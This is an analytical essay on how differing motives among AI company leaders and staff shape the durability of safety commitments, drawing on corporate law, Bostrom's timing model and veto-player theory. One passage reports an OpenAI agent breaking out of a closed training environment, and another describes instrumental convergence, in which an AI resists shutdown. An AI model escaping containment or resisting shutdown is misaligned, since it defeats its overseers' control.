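# How differing personal motives among AI developers affect the durability of safety commitments

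## What is a safety commitment, and what does it mean for one to last?

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) make public promises about the dangers of their products. They promise to keep their systems out of certain uses, to delay a release until safeguards are ready, to give money away, or to let outsiders overrule them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and judged voluntary promises by the leading laboratories the weakest in design. Rost also describes these promises as the mechanism in operation for the most capable systems.

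The people who make these promises want different things from AI. Some mainly want to prevent a catastrophe, while others want to cure disease, get rich, beat a rival or decide who controls the technology. A group has mixed motives when its members support the same project for different reasons. A promise that suits everyone in such a group at the start may suit only some of them once keeping it takes money or time.

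In 2018 Google published seven principles for its work on AI and a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google called the principles "concrete standards", but also said it was willing to adapt as it learned. In February 2025 it removed both commitments (AFP, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote then that there was a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security.

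Motives, competition or beliefs could explain why Google changed its mind. If it was motives, the people in charge wanted something else, perhaps government contracts, more than they wanted the promise. If it was competition, rivals' progress would have led almost anyone in their position to the same decision. If it was beliefs, their goals stayed the same, but they came to think the promise no longer served those goals. Hassabis and Manyika's wording fits competition and beliefs, but that is weak evidence, since few companies would announce that they had put money first.

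### Three developers

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work) benefits all of humanity. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger-scale research, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and reorganised that subsidiary in October 2025.

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed its initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each.

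Google DeepMind grew out of DeepMind, a London company that Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. It is a division of Google's parent, Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation.

### Kinds of commitment

A safety commitment is a developer's stated promise to limit, delay, fund or submit to something for the sake of safety. Cautious conduct alone does not qualify. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The pause was cautious conduct, and it would become a commitment to the extent that the company promised to continue it until some condition was met.

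Safety commitments can be sorted by their amendment rule, meaning whose consent is needed to change them, and by whether they have an outside enforcer. An outside enforcer is a court, regulator, trustee or contract partner that can hold the developer to the commitment and does not bear the burden of keeping it.

| Kind | Example | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement or charter | OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity | The board; stockholders too, if the words are in a company's certificate of incorporation | Nobody, for words on a website; a state attorney general, for a charity's legal purpose |
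| Ownership structure | The OpenAI nonprofit's power to appoint the for-profit company's directors | Whoever holds the votes that the corporate documents require | The holder of the special rights; for a charity, an attorney general |
| Internal risk policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company's board | Mostly the company itself; a regulator, where a law refers to the policy |
| Pledge of resources | Anthropic's pledge of stock to a public benefit fund | The giver, until the gift is final | Nobody, unless a contract or deed binds the giver |
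| Pledge to a government | Companies' promise at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish risk policies | Each company, for itself | Nobody in court; governments and the press can complain |
| Contract term | The independent panel that verifies AGI under OpenAI's deal with Microsoft | Both parties together | Either party, in court |
| Law | California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish risk policies | The legislature | The state, through fines |

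Much of the later history concerns internal risk policies, which are the easiest commitments to misread. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risk as its models grow more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic announced in 2023 that changes to the policy would need approval from its board, after consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The consultation requirement does not let the trustees veto changes.

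Such policies also vary in how much they promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the risk policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are strict for such a young field, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its written policy. The wording of the policies matters more here than the scores. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as a pause in development, and several measured risk relative to their competitors. Promises worded this way are hard to break, so the fact that one has lasted is little evidence of a company's commitment.

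The parties to a contract can enforce it, but they do so to protect their own interests. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, reported that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI models that an independent panel has verified. Microsoft has a strong reason to enforce that access, but it is less clear that it would go to court over a term that protected only the public.

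Law looks the firmest of the seven, but it has limits. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published policy, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A maximum fine is roughly a thousandth of one percent of the approximately $93.5 billion that investors paid for shares in Anthropic's offering. Fining companies for violating their own policies also gives them a reason to write policies they can hardly violate. Governments also change their minds. AFP noted that President Trump quickly rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI safety practices after taking office in 2025.

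### Who controls the company, and who profits

A nonprofit has no owners to pay. Its directors must serve its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can act against them if they don't. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI, the Foundation held only 26% of the company's shares when the restructuring closed in October 2025, while Microsoft held about 27% and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. So, at least on paper, a nonprofit can control a company even when others hold most of the financial stake. In practice, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would be overseeing their own decisions.

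OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in the company's certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public offering, gives the company's public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

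The statute does not specify how much weight each interest gets in the balance. A director meets the duty by making an informed, disinterested decision, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could probably meet that standard whether it withdrew a profitable model on safety grounds or kept it on sale.

Public benefit corporation status mostly permits directors to weigh considerations besides shareholder returns. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above Twitter's estimated worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations, but they would not have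 been required to refuse.

Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made a suit far easier to bring. At the $965 billion valuation Anthropic gave for its May 2026 funding round, 2% was worth about $19 billion. Since the offering, about 24,000 shares, valued at the offering price, have been enough. A campaign group with a rich donor could buy that many, but it would still have to meet the other conditions for such suits and then win under the lenient standard. Ordinary stockholders cannot be relied on to protect safety, because they bear part of the cost when the company puts safety ahead of profit.

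The statute also requires a report to stockholders at least every two years, on objectives and measures that the board picks. The report does not have to be public or use an outside standard. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) goes further, with a public text, a promise of annual editions and a closing commentary from the trust, but the company still defines success.

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, or in rights to shares, so staff grow richer as the company's value rises. OpenAI once capped the profits that its backers could take. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, those caps are gone, and employees, investors and the Foundation now all hold ordinary equity that grows in proportion to the company's value.

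Shares in an unlisted company are hard to turn into cash. A tender offer lets staff sell them to the company or an investor at a set price within a set period. In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Outside investors bought the shares in earlier rounds, including one of $6.6 billion in October 2025. Two months before the August deal, Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at US$14 billion.

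An employee who is waiting for a tender offer has a reason to avoid anything that might lower the price or cancel the sale, including a public quarrel over safety. Once the money has arrived, they can better afford to resign in protest. People who plan to give their money away can also want a high share price. Ortutay reported that Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund and that its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their fortunes. Both gifts grow with the company's value, so it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether someone wants to get rich or to give a fortune away.

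### Four tests of durability

A commitment is durable if it remains in force and people still obey it after keeping it begins to hurt the developer. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar point about Anthropic, telling Ortutay that the real test comes if the public benefit turns out to be expensive. Four tests help apply this definition.

1. *Text.* The words of the promise still stand, with the same force.
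2. *Cost.* The developer obeyed the promise when obedience meant losing money, time or position.
3. *Succession.* The promise outlived the people who wrote it, whether they left or lost power.
4. *Consent.* Dropping the promise needed the agreement of someone who would lose by that.

The text test has to follow a particular promise, not a document's title, because a policy can keep its name through many revisions yet lose a central clause. Revisions can accumulate quickly: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0. Some revisions are sensible corrections, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification. They point out that outsiders can hardly tell a correction from a retreat when a company doesn't publish a log of its changes and the reasons for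 them.

How much a company gave up to keep a commitment is the hardest thing to judge, because outsiders seldom see it. A developer that promises to stop if its model reaches some dangerous ability, and whose model never does, has kept its word without giving anything up, so its promise is best described as untested.

The consent test describes a rule that anyone can look up before trouble starts, whereas the text, cost and succession tests describe what happened to a promise. That makes the consent test useful for prediction, but counting a promise as durable only because its amendment rule is strict would be circular. The promise still has to survive an occasion when its makers wanted to drop it. The person whose consent the rule requires must also stand to lose something if the promise is dropped. A director whose shares would rise in that case has little reason to protect it.

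Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance fail the text test because the company dropped them. The succession test never applied, since Sundar Pichai, who announced the pledges in 2018, was still chief executive when that happened. There is little evidence on the cost test. Google gave up a Pentagon project on identifying targets, but according to AFP, employees protested the project before the company issued its principles, so the protest may have influenced the decision more than the pledges did. On the consent test, the pledges were Google's own statement of policy, and the employees who had pressed for limits on military work had no vote on whether to keep them.

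## What do the people building advanced AI want from it?

The Google employees who protested the Pentagon project and the executives who later dropped the weapons pledge worked on the same technology but disagreed about how it should be used. Such disagreements often start with what people hope to get from AI. The motives that developers have stated, or that others have attributed to them, fall into roughly seven kinds, and several industry leaders have voiced more than one.

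### Seven motives

Fear of a catastrophe has led some people to build AI and others to oppose it. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and now runs its rival xAI, told a jury in April 2026 that AI "could kill us all", according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a forum post from 2023, lists possible reasons for building a technology one fears. A cautious developer may want to build AGI before a careless one does, or before China does, and researchers may need current large models to learn how to control future ones.

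Other developers talk mostly about benefits. Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on his blog of "a world where we cure all diseases", and suggested in a later post that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to work out how to cure cancer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made a similar case. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* imagines AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade, as the mathematician Olle Haggstrom recounts in *Full speed ahead!*

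Lab leaders seldom say that they are motivated by money. Altman has called more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue", but he was writing about the company's income. Accusations of greed tend to come from opponents. In his lawsuit, Musk accuses Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of stealing a charity, and Roytburg notes that Musk was himself seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft. We can infer little from the leaders' silence, because people find it embarrassing to admit that they want to get rich, and shares can make them richer whether they admit it or not.

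Curiosity is an easier motive to admit. Altman describes people as tool-builders with "an inherent drive to understand and create". In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that nobody knows how far beyond human intelligence AI can go, "but we are about to find out". A pause in development directly frustrates this motive, even if it costs no money.

The wish to control AI, or to keep a rival from controlling it, goes back to OpenAI's beginnings. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which their court case later made public, Altman wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. In April 2026, after someone threw an incendiary device at his house, he wrote in a post that AI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things", as PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reported. The Decoder's *Man who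 firebombed Sam Altman's home* quotes his remedy, "for no one to have the ring". Someone who wants to control AI and someone who wants to keep others from controlling it will both race to build it first, so for a long time they behave alike.

Wanting national advantage is a more respectable version of the same wish. Altman complained in 2025 that other countries were building chip factories and power supplies much faster than the United States, and said "we want to help turn that tide". Hassabis and Manyika gave a related reason when Google dropped its pledges.

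Some people would welcome machines as humanity's successors, even if humans died out. The best-known person said to hold this view is Google co-founder Larry Page, though most of the evidence comes from Elon Musk.

### The quarrel between Musk and Page

Musk testified in his case against OpenAI that he had met Page in 2015 and that Page had predicted an AI utopia. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk called that insane, and Page then called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that remark, and that Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI.

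Musk had reason to tell the story this way, because he was suing OpenAI for abandoning a charitable purpose and the story puts the safety of humanity at the company's origin. OpenAI's lead counsel told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and had "sour grapes". Accounts from outside the courtroom differ on the details. The New York Times placed the argument at a party, where some of the guests gathered to listen. In that version, Page expected humans to merge with machines, after which many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013. An argument like this very probably took place, but Page's exact position is uncertain, and he may have expected machines to win without being glad about it.

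If Musk's version is right, he and Page disagreed about goals. No safety test could have settled their disagreement, because Page would have accepted the outcome such a test is meant to rule out. He might still have kept a safety promise for other reasons, such as Google's reputation or legal exposure, but only as long as those reasons lasted.

### Longer life for people now alive

Even a motive that looks harmless, such as the wish to cure disease, can justify taking enormous risks. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about human extinction, sets out the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he asks how much risk would be worth running for the sake of people alive today. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people.

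Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average. Suppose also that superintelligence, if it goes well, cuts everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, a launch raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The 1,400 does most of the work. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same inequality would allow a risk of at most one in three.

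Bostrom then lets the developer delay the launch. Each year of delay gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but about one in forty people die each year in the meantime. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would save fewer expected years of life than that year's ordinary deaths would take. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about seven years, by which time the risk is near 10%. The wait is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and usually also if progress is very slow, because waiting then does little to lower the risk.

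In a more detailed version, safety work goes fastest just after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study the real thing. The best plan is often to hurry until that point and then pause for some months or a few years, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer who accepted this argument would have good reason to keep a promise of a short pause late in development and equally good reason to break a promise of a long pause early on, even if both promises appeared in the same policy document.

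Haggstrom finds the paper reckless. He objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and doesn't mention consent. He also guesses that most ordinary people would think you had lost your mind if you offered them a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. Bostrom does say that he has left future generations to later work and that the analysis alone supports no particular policy, which Haggstrom calls a deniability clause. Leaving out future generations matters because Bostrom's own 2003 work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if one counts everybody who might live later. The paper is more convincing as an account of what one motive implies than as advice.

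### Different ends or different beliefs

Bostrom's inequality also helps to separate disagreements about risk from disagreements about goals. Suppose two people care only about the life expectancy of people now alive. One puts the risk from superintelligence at 50% and wants to build it, while the other puts the risk at 99% and wants to stop. Because they share a goal, good evidence about the risk could lead them to agree. A third person also puts the risk at 50% but cares about future generations as well. This person might accept a delay of many decades to reduce the risk, and no measurement of the risk would persuade them to hurry for the sake of people now alive.

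Amodei and Haggstrom come fairly close to the first pair. Both think AI could cause a catastrophe and want to prevent one. They disagree about instrumental convergence, the prediction that an AI with almost any goal will tend to seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help it reach the goal. In a January 2026 essay that Haggstrom quotes, Amodei argues that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theories of AI behaviour turn out wrong. Haggstrom replies that if Amodei's experience gives him grounds for optimism, he should explain his reasoning to everyone in detail. Amodei runs one of the leading AI developers, while Haggstrom thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

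The distinction affects which commitments can last. When a commitment becomes hard to keep, people who share a goal can appeal to that goal, though they may still disagree bitterly about whether the commitment serves it. People with different goals can agree on the same commitment for years, until a single change in circumstances leaves one side with no reason to keep it.

### What the leaders have written

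The January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns that AI will "test who we are as a species", according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. Its chapters cover misuse of AI, systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, the concentration of power, lost jobs and unforeseen dangers. Yet its last line is "We have no time to lose", and Haggstrom reads the essay as insisting that there is no alternative to pushing ahead.

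Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, written seven months earlier, is much more cheerful. It proposes to solve alignment first, by ensuring that AI systems act on what people really want, and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. Even a sympathetic commentary, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer". The two essays differ more in mood than in practical conclusion, since both men went on building AI.

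By July 2026 the differences were sharper. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes rival proposals from that month. Hassabis suggested an industry-funded body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips that help China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted "personal superintelligence" for everyone, as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. Axios calls these "competing theories of danger", in which Huang and Zuckerberg fear concentrated control and Amodei fears that dangerous abilities will spread.

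That reading is generous because it treats the dispute as one of beliefs, when some of the proposals also suit their proponents' businesses. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models, which open models undercut. The arguments may still be correct and sincere, but we can't learn much about their proponents' motives from them.

Altman changed his position the most over the following months. On 30 November 2026 he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which describes human control as both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit it. The essay looks at AI through "commercial, national, and human" lenses, so it deliberately combines several of the seven motives. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the two as saying they would "rather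 never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. A week later Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had found this conclusion hard to accept, according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. He said he was no longer very confident that AI could take over its own improvement without something going wrong for people.

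This looks like a change of belief, but self-interest could also explain the essay. In 2025 Altman already wanted superintelligence to be safe and widely shared, and by late 2026 he had become more worried about safety. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious labs aren't left behind, but such rules would also help any lab that feared losing a race. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check on the labs or what would happen to one that cheated. OpenAI's stated aims have also shifted before. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* notes that the company's 2026 principles mention AGI only in passing, although OpenAI was founded to build it for everyone's benefit.

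### How to tell what someone wants

Public statements are weak evidence of what AI developers want, because a lab leader who addresses regulators, investors and recruits at once has every reason to emphasise what each of them likes to hear. Even an honest leader may have no single motive to report. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer remarked that OpenAI's early history looked like the work of "an incredibly ambitious young man", and asked for Altman's personal reason. Altman began his answer with a belief about building AGI that he said he had always held. Both ambition and belief could have motivated him, and he might not know in what proportion.

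Self-interest also distorts what people believe. Haggstrom suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does, and that they make him too receptive to arguments for speed. He offers no private evidence for this, so it remains a guess. But a founder who would lose a life's work by stopping does have a strong motive to find the case for stopping unconvincing, and can do so sincerely. Bostrom adds that people misunderstand their own interests and adjust what they say to fit social norms.

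The best evidence of developers' motives is sworn testimony, along with notes and letters that their writers never expected to become public. Witnesses risk prosecution if they lie, and hostile lawyers question them. Even then, statements that hurt the speaker generally deserve the most weight. Musk risked little by claiming to have talked to "anyone and everyone" about AI safety. His acknowledgement that xAI is a for-profit company, reported in Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), is more informative. So is his admission, reported in *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, that he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them. These answers make it harder to believe that safety came first at his own company, though he might fear AI and still neglect the paperwork. Private documents, such as the OpenAI founders'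 emails from 2017 and Brockman's notes, can reveal more because their writers weren't trying to persuade a jury.

In October 2026 Altman described three possible futures to OpenAI employees, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, gives the details. An international agency might inspect the most advanced developers, the main labs might merge, or one company might get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman favoured the agency and rejected domination by one company, but he also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind while the others decided. What he told staff matches his public position, which counts slightly in favour of his sincerity, though anyone who addresses a large company should expect a leak.

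What a company gives up can also be evidence of its motives. On the day OpenAI published its essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, also reports a new rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In September, after one of its agents broke out of a closed training environment, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models, Constantin reports, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Both accounts of what was given up come from the companies themselves. These choices can also serve several motives at once. For example, better security keeps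 a dangerous model away from criminals and protects the company's most valuable property.

Public statements are the weakest evidence of developers' motives, but some are better than others. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* asks labs to name the observations that would lead them to stop. A leader who did that would make a commitment outsiders could check later, unlike one who only expressed general concern. One reader of the post wanted labs to also separate their altruistic motives from their personal ones, which would be useful if people could do it reliably.

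The motives of ordinary staff are harder to determine than those of their bosses, since few of them testify or publish manifestos. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to create international tools for deliberately slowing AI if it began to advance beyond human control. The signers selected themselves, and the petition recorded what they supported but not why. Someone could sign out of fear for humanity, to slow a competitor, or because signing seemed safe. On the last possibility, Axios reports that Altman told journalists OpenAI researchers had helped shape the text.

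A survey could reveal more about developers' motives than a petition, but only if it asked the right questions. Asking researchers how likely they think a catastrophe is would measure their beliefs about risk. To learn about motives, a survey would have to promise anonymity to a random sample of lab staff and ask them about trade-offs, such as how much of their equity they would give up for a six-month delay. Even then, the answers would be hypothetical, since respondents wouldn't have to give up any shares.

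## Do mixed motives make a commitment weaker or stronger in theory?

We can work out what should happen to a promise when the staff of an AI company want different things, even if nobody can measure what they want. Members who never cared much about the promise will want to drop it once it becomes a burden. But a few who care a great deal may keep defending it after a group of mildly concerned people would have given up. Economists and political scientists have studied both effects, mostly in ordinary firms, legislatures and public services. Much depends on who has to agree before the promise can change.

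### Why people with different aims make the same promise

The organisation theorist James March argued in a 1962 paper that a business firm is a political coalition. He and the economist Richard Cyert developed the idea a year later in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes their starting point: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." Staff, managers and investors want different things, and an executive has to keep the support of enough of them for the firm to function.

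Executives gain the support of people with different motives through what Cyert and March call side payments. Some members receive money or authority, but many receive a promise about what the organisation will do. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over most of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. Such promises are common inside organisations because these decisions are hard to write into an enforceable contract.

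A safety promise can be a side payment too. A lab that needs researchers who worry about safety may promise to pause at a dangerous point as part of what it offers them to join. The promise should last about as long as the lab needs those researchers. If equally good researchers who don't care about pausing become available, or if investors become harder to replace than researchers, the executives have less reason to keep it. An executive can also promise caution to the researchers and fast growth to the investors, and may later be unable to keep both promises.

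The members of such a coalition need not agree on their reasons. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes two ways people who disagree about deep questions can share a constitution. They can agree on abstract words, such as "freedom of speech", while disagreeing about what the words require. They can also agree on a particular practice while disagreeing about why it is right.

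OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity is abstract, so someone who wants to cure disease quickly and someone who wants to avoid extinction can both sign it sincerely, then cite it against each other. Such wording tends to last on paper because it rules out so little. A rule that the lab must guard its model weights against theft commits people to a specific practice. People who fear a catastrophe want the rule, and so do investors protecting an asset and officials worried about a rival country. Mixed motives make this promise stronger because if one reason disappears, the others still support it. A promise to pause has less support, because the delay that protects the public also frustrates anyone who mainly wants profit, discovery or victory.

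Founders can also try to weaken their profit motive in advance by giving up the right to take profits. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) models a market in which customers and donors cannot fully check the quality of what they pay for. The owner of an ordinary firm can cut quality after being paid and keep the savings. A nonprofit's founder gains less from doing this because they cannot take the savings as profit. People who understand this will pay or give more, so even a completely selfish founder may choose nonprofit status. According to a commentary from SIOE, a scholarly society for institutional economics, the same weak incentives also make the organisation worse at controlling costs.

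Safety is a quality that outsiders cannot check, since they rarely see how carefully a lab tests its AI systems. The model therefore gives some reason to expect a nonprofit lab to keep an expensive promise for longer, at least when the temptation is money. Nonprofit status does much less to restrain a director who wants glory or to beat a rival. It may also not last, because a selfish founder who chose it has a reason to abandon it if the lab comes to need billions from profit-seeking investors more than it needs the trust of donors and recruits.

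Glaeser and Shleifer add that founders who care about quality for its own sake have even more reason to choose nonprofit status, so the choice can signal that they care. The signal is weak because selfish founders sometimes make the same choice.

### Who decides what the promise means

A promise to pause until safeguards are ready doesn't settle who decides whether they are ready. Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves some situations open. ProMarket explains that whoever holds the "residual right of control" decides what happens to an asset in every situation the contract doesn't cover. Oliver Hart and Sanford Grossman, who developed the theory in the 1980s, equated this right with ownership. Hart says in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that it is sometimes more efficient for one owner to hold all these rights and sometimes better to split them.

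In a lab with mixed motives, the person who decides what counts as "ready" matters far more than the average member. If a chief executive who fears a catastrophe is replaced by one who wants market share, the threshold can fall without anyone editing the policy. A lab could reduce this danger by giving the decision to someone else or by writing a more exact promise. But the technology changes every few months, so an exact promise may soon refer to the wrong tests.

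The theory has had serious critics, including Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. VoxEU, an economics site, reports that Hart moved on to other work because of their argument. They showed, roughly, that people who can foresee their gains and losses can often design a contract that covers events they can't describe beforehand. These contracts are elaborate, and a lab's published safety policy is nothing like them, so the older point about who fills the gaps still seems right for such policies.

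Much of the information a decision-maker relies on comes from people who care about the result. Cyert and March expected members of a firm to slant their reports to steer decisions, and expected everyone else to discount those reports accordingly. Suppose a lab has promised to pause if its tests show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Researchers who want a pause may stress the worrying results, while a product team stresses how artificial the tests were. Each side learns to distrust the other's summaries, so a real warning can fail to persuade the people who most need to hear it, even if nobody has lied.

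### Who can stop a repeal

The political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) compares political systems by which alternatives all the veto players would prefer to the current policy. That set of alternatives generally shrinks as the number of veto players grows and as their aims move further apart. It also shrinks when a body needs a larger majority to act. When the set is empty, the policy stays as it is, however many people dislike it.

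Tsebelis illustrates this with the European Union. Member governments had made decisions unanimously, so each was a veto player. In 1987 they adopted qualified majority voting, and within five years they had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market. The governments still disagreed, but a single government could no longer block the rest.

Suppose that 100 people at a lab vote on whether to keep a safety promise to pause. Thirty of them value the promise at 10 units each, 45 value it at 4, and 25 value it at 1. If they keep it, every voter loses the same amount, c, in money, time or position. Each person votes to keep the promise unless c is greater than the value they place on it.

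At c = 2, 75 people would keep the promise. If a rival's progress raises c to 5, only 30 would. Under simple majority rule, the group drops the promise as soon as c passes 4, because the 45 people in the middle then stop supporting it.

If repeal instead needs at least 75% of the votes, the 70 votes for it at c = 5 are too few. The other 30 can block repeal until c passes 10.

In a uniform lab where all 100 people value the promise at 5.05, the average in the mixed lab, everyone keeps the promise until c passes 5.05, and then everyone drops it. A stricter amendment rule makes no difference, because there is no minority that wants to use it to block the change.

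| Lab | Promise falls under simple majority rule | Promise falls if repeal needs 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed (values of 10, 4 and 1) | once c passes 4 | once c passes 10 |
| Uniform (everyone at 5.05) | once c passes 5.05 | once c passes 5.05 |

So the amendment rule decides whether mixed motives help or harm the promise. The harm under simple majority rule depends on the numbers, because it arises when a minority cares intensely and the voter in the middle cares less than the average. If 60 people valued the promise at 8 and the other 40 at 0.625, the average would still be 5.05, but a simple majority would keep the promise until c passed 8. Promises therefore need special protection in labs where only a committed minority cares a lot, but not in labs where most people do.

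A promise that lasts longer is not always better. At c = 8, the promise costs the mixed lab's voters 800 units in total and is worth only 505 to them, yet the 30 can still keep it in force. Tsebelis stresses that whether people like a policy's stability depends on whether they like the policy. A rule that makes a promise hard to drop can make it equally hard to correct. But the 505 counts only what the promise is worth to the voters. If it also protects millions of people outside the lab, it could be well worth keeping at a cost of 800.

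The majority could also break the blocking minority by compensating a few of its members. At c = 5, repeal would benefit each of the 45 by 1 unit and each of the 25 by 4, a total gain of 145. They need only five more votes. Each of the 30 would lose 5 units from repeal, so the majority could compensate five of them with about 25 units in total and keep most of its gain. Whether this works depends on motives. A researcher who regards the promise as one benefit of the job among several might accept a bigger team or more computing power instead. Someone who thinks the promise prevents mass death may refuse any offer, which makes a blocking minority much harder to break.

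### When members can leave

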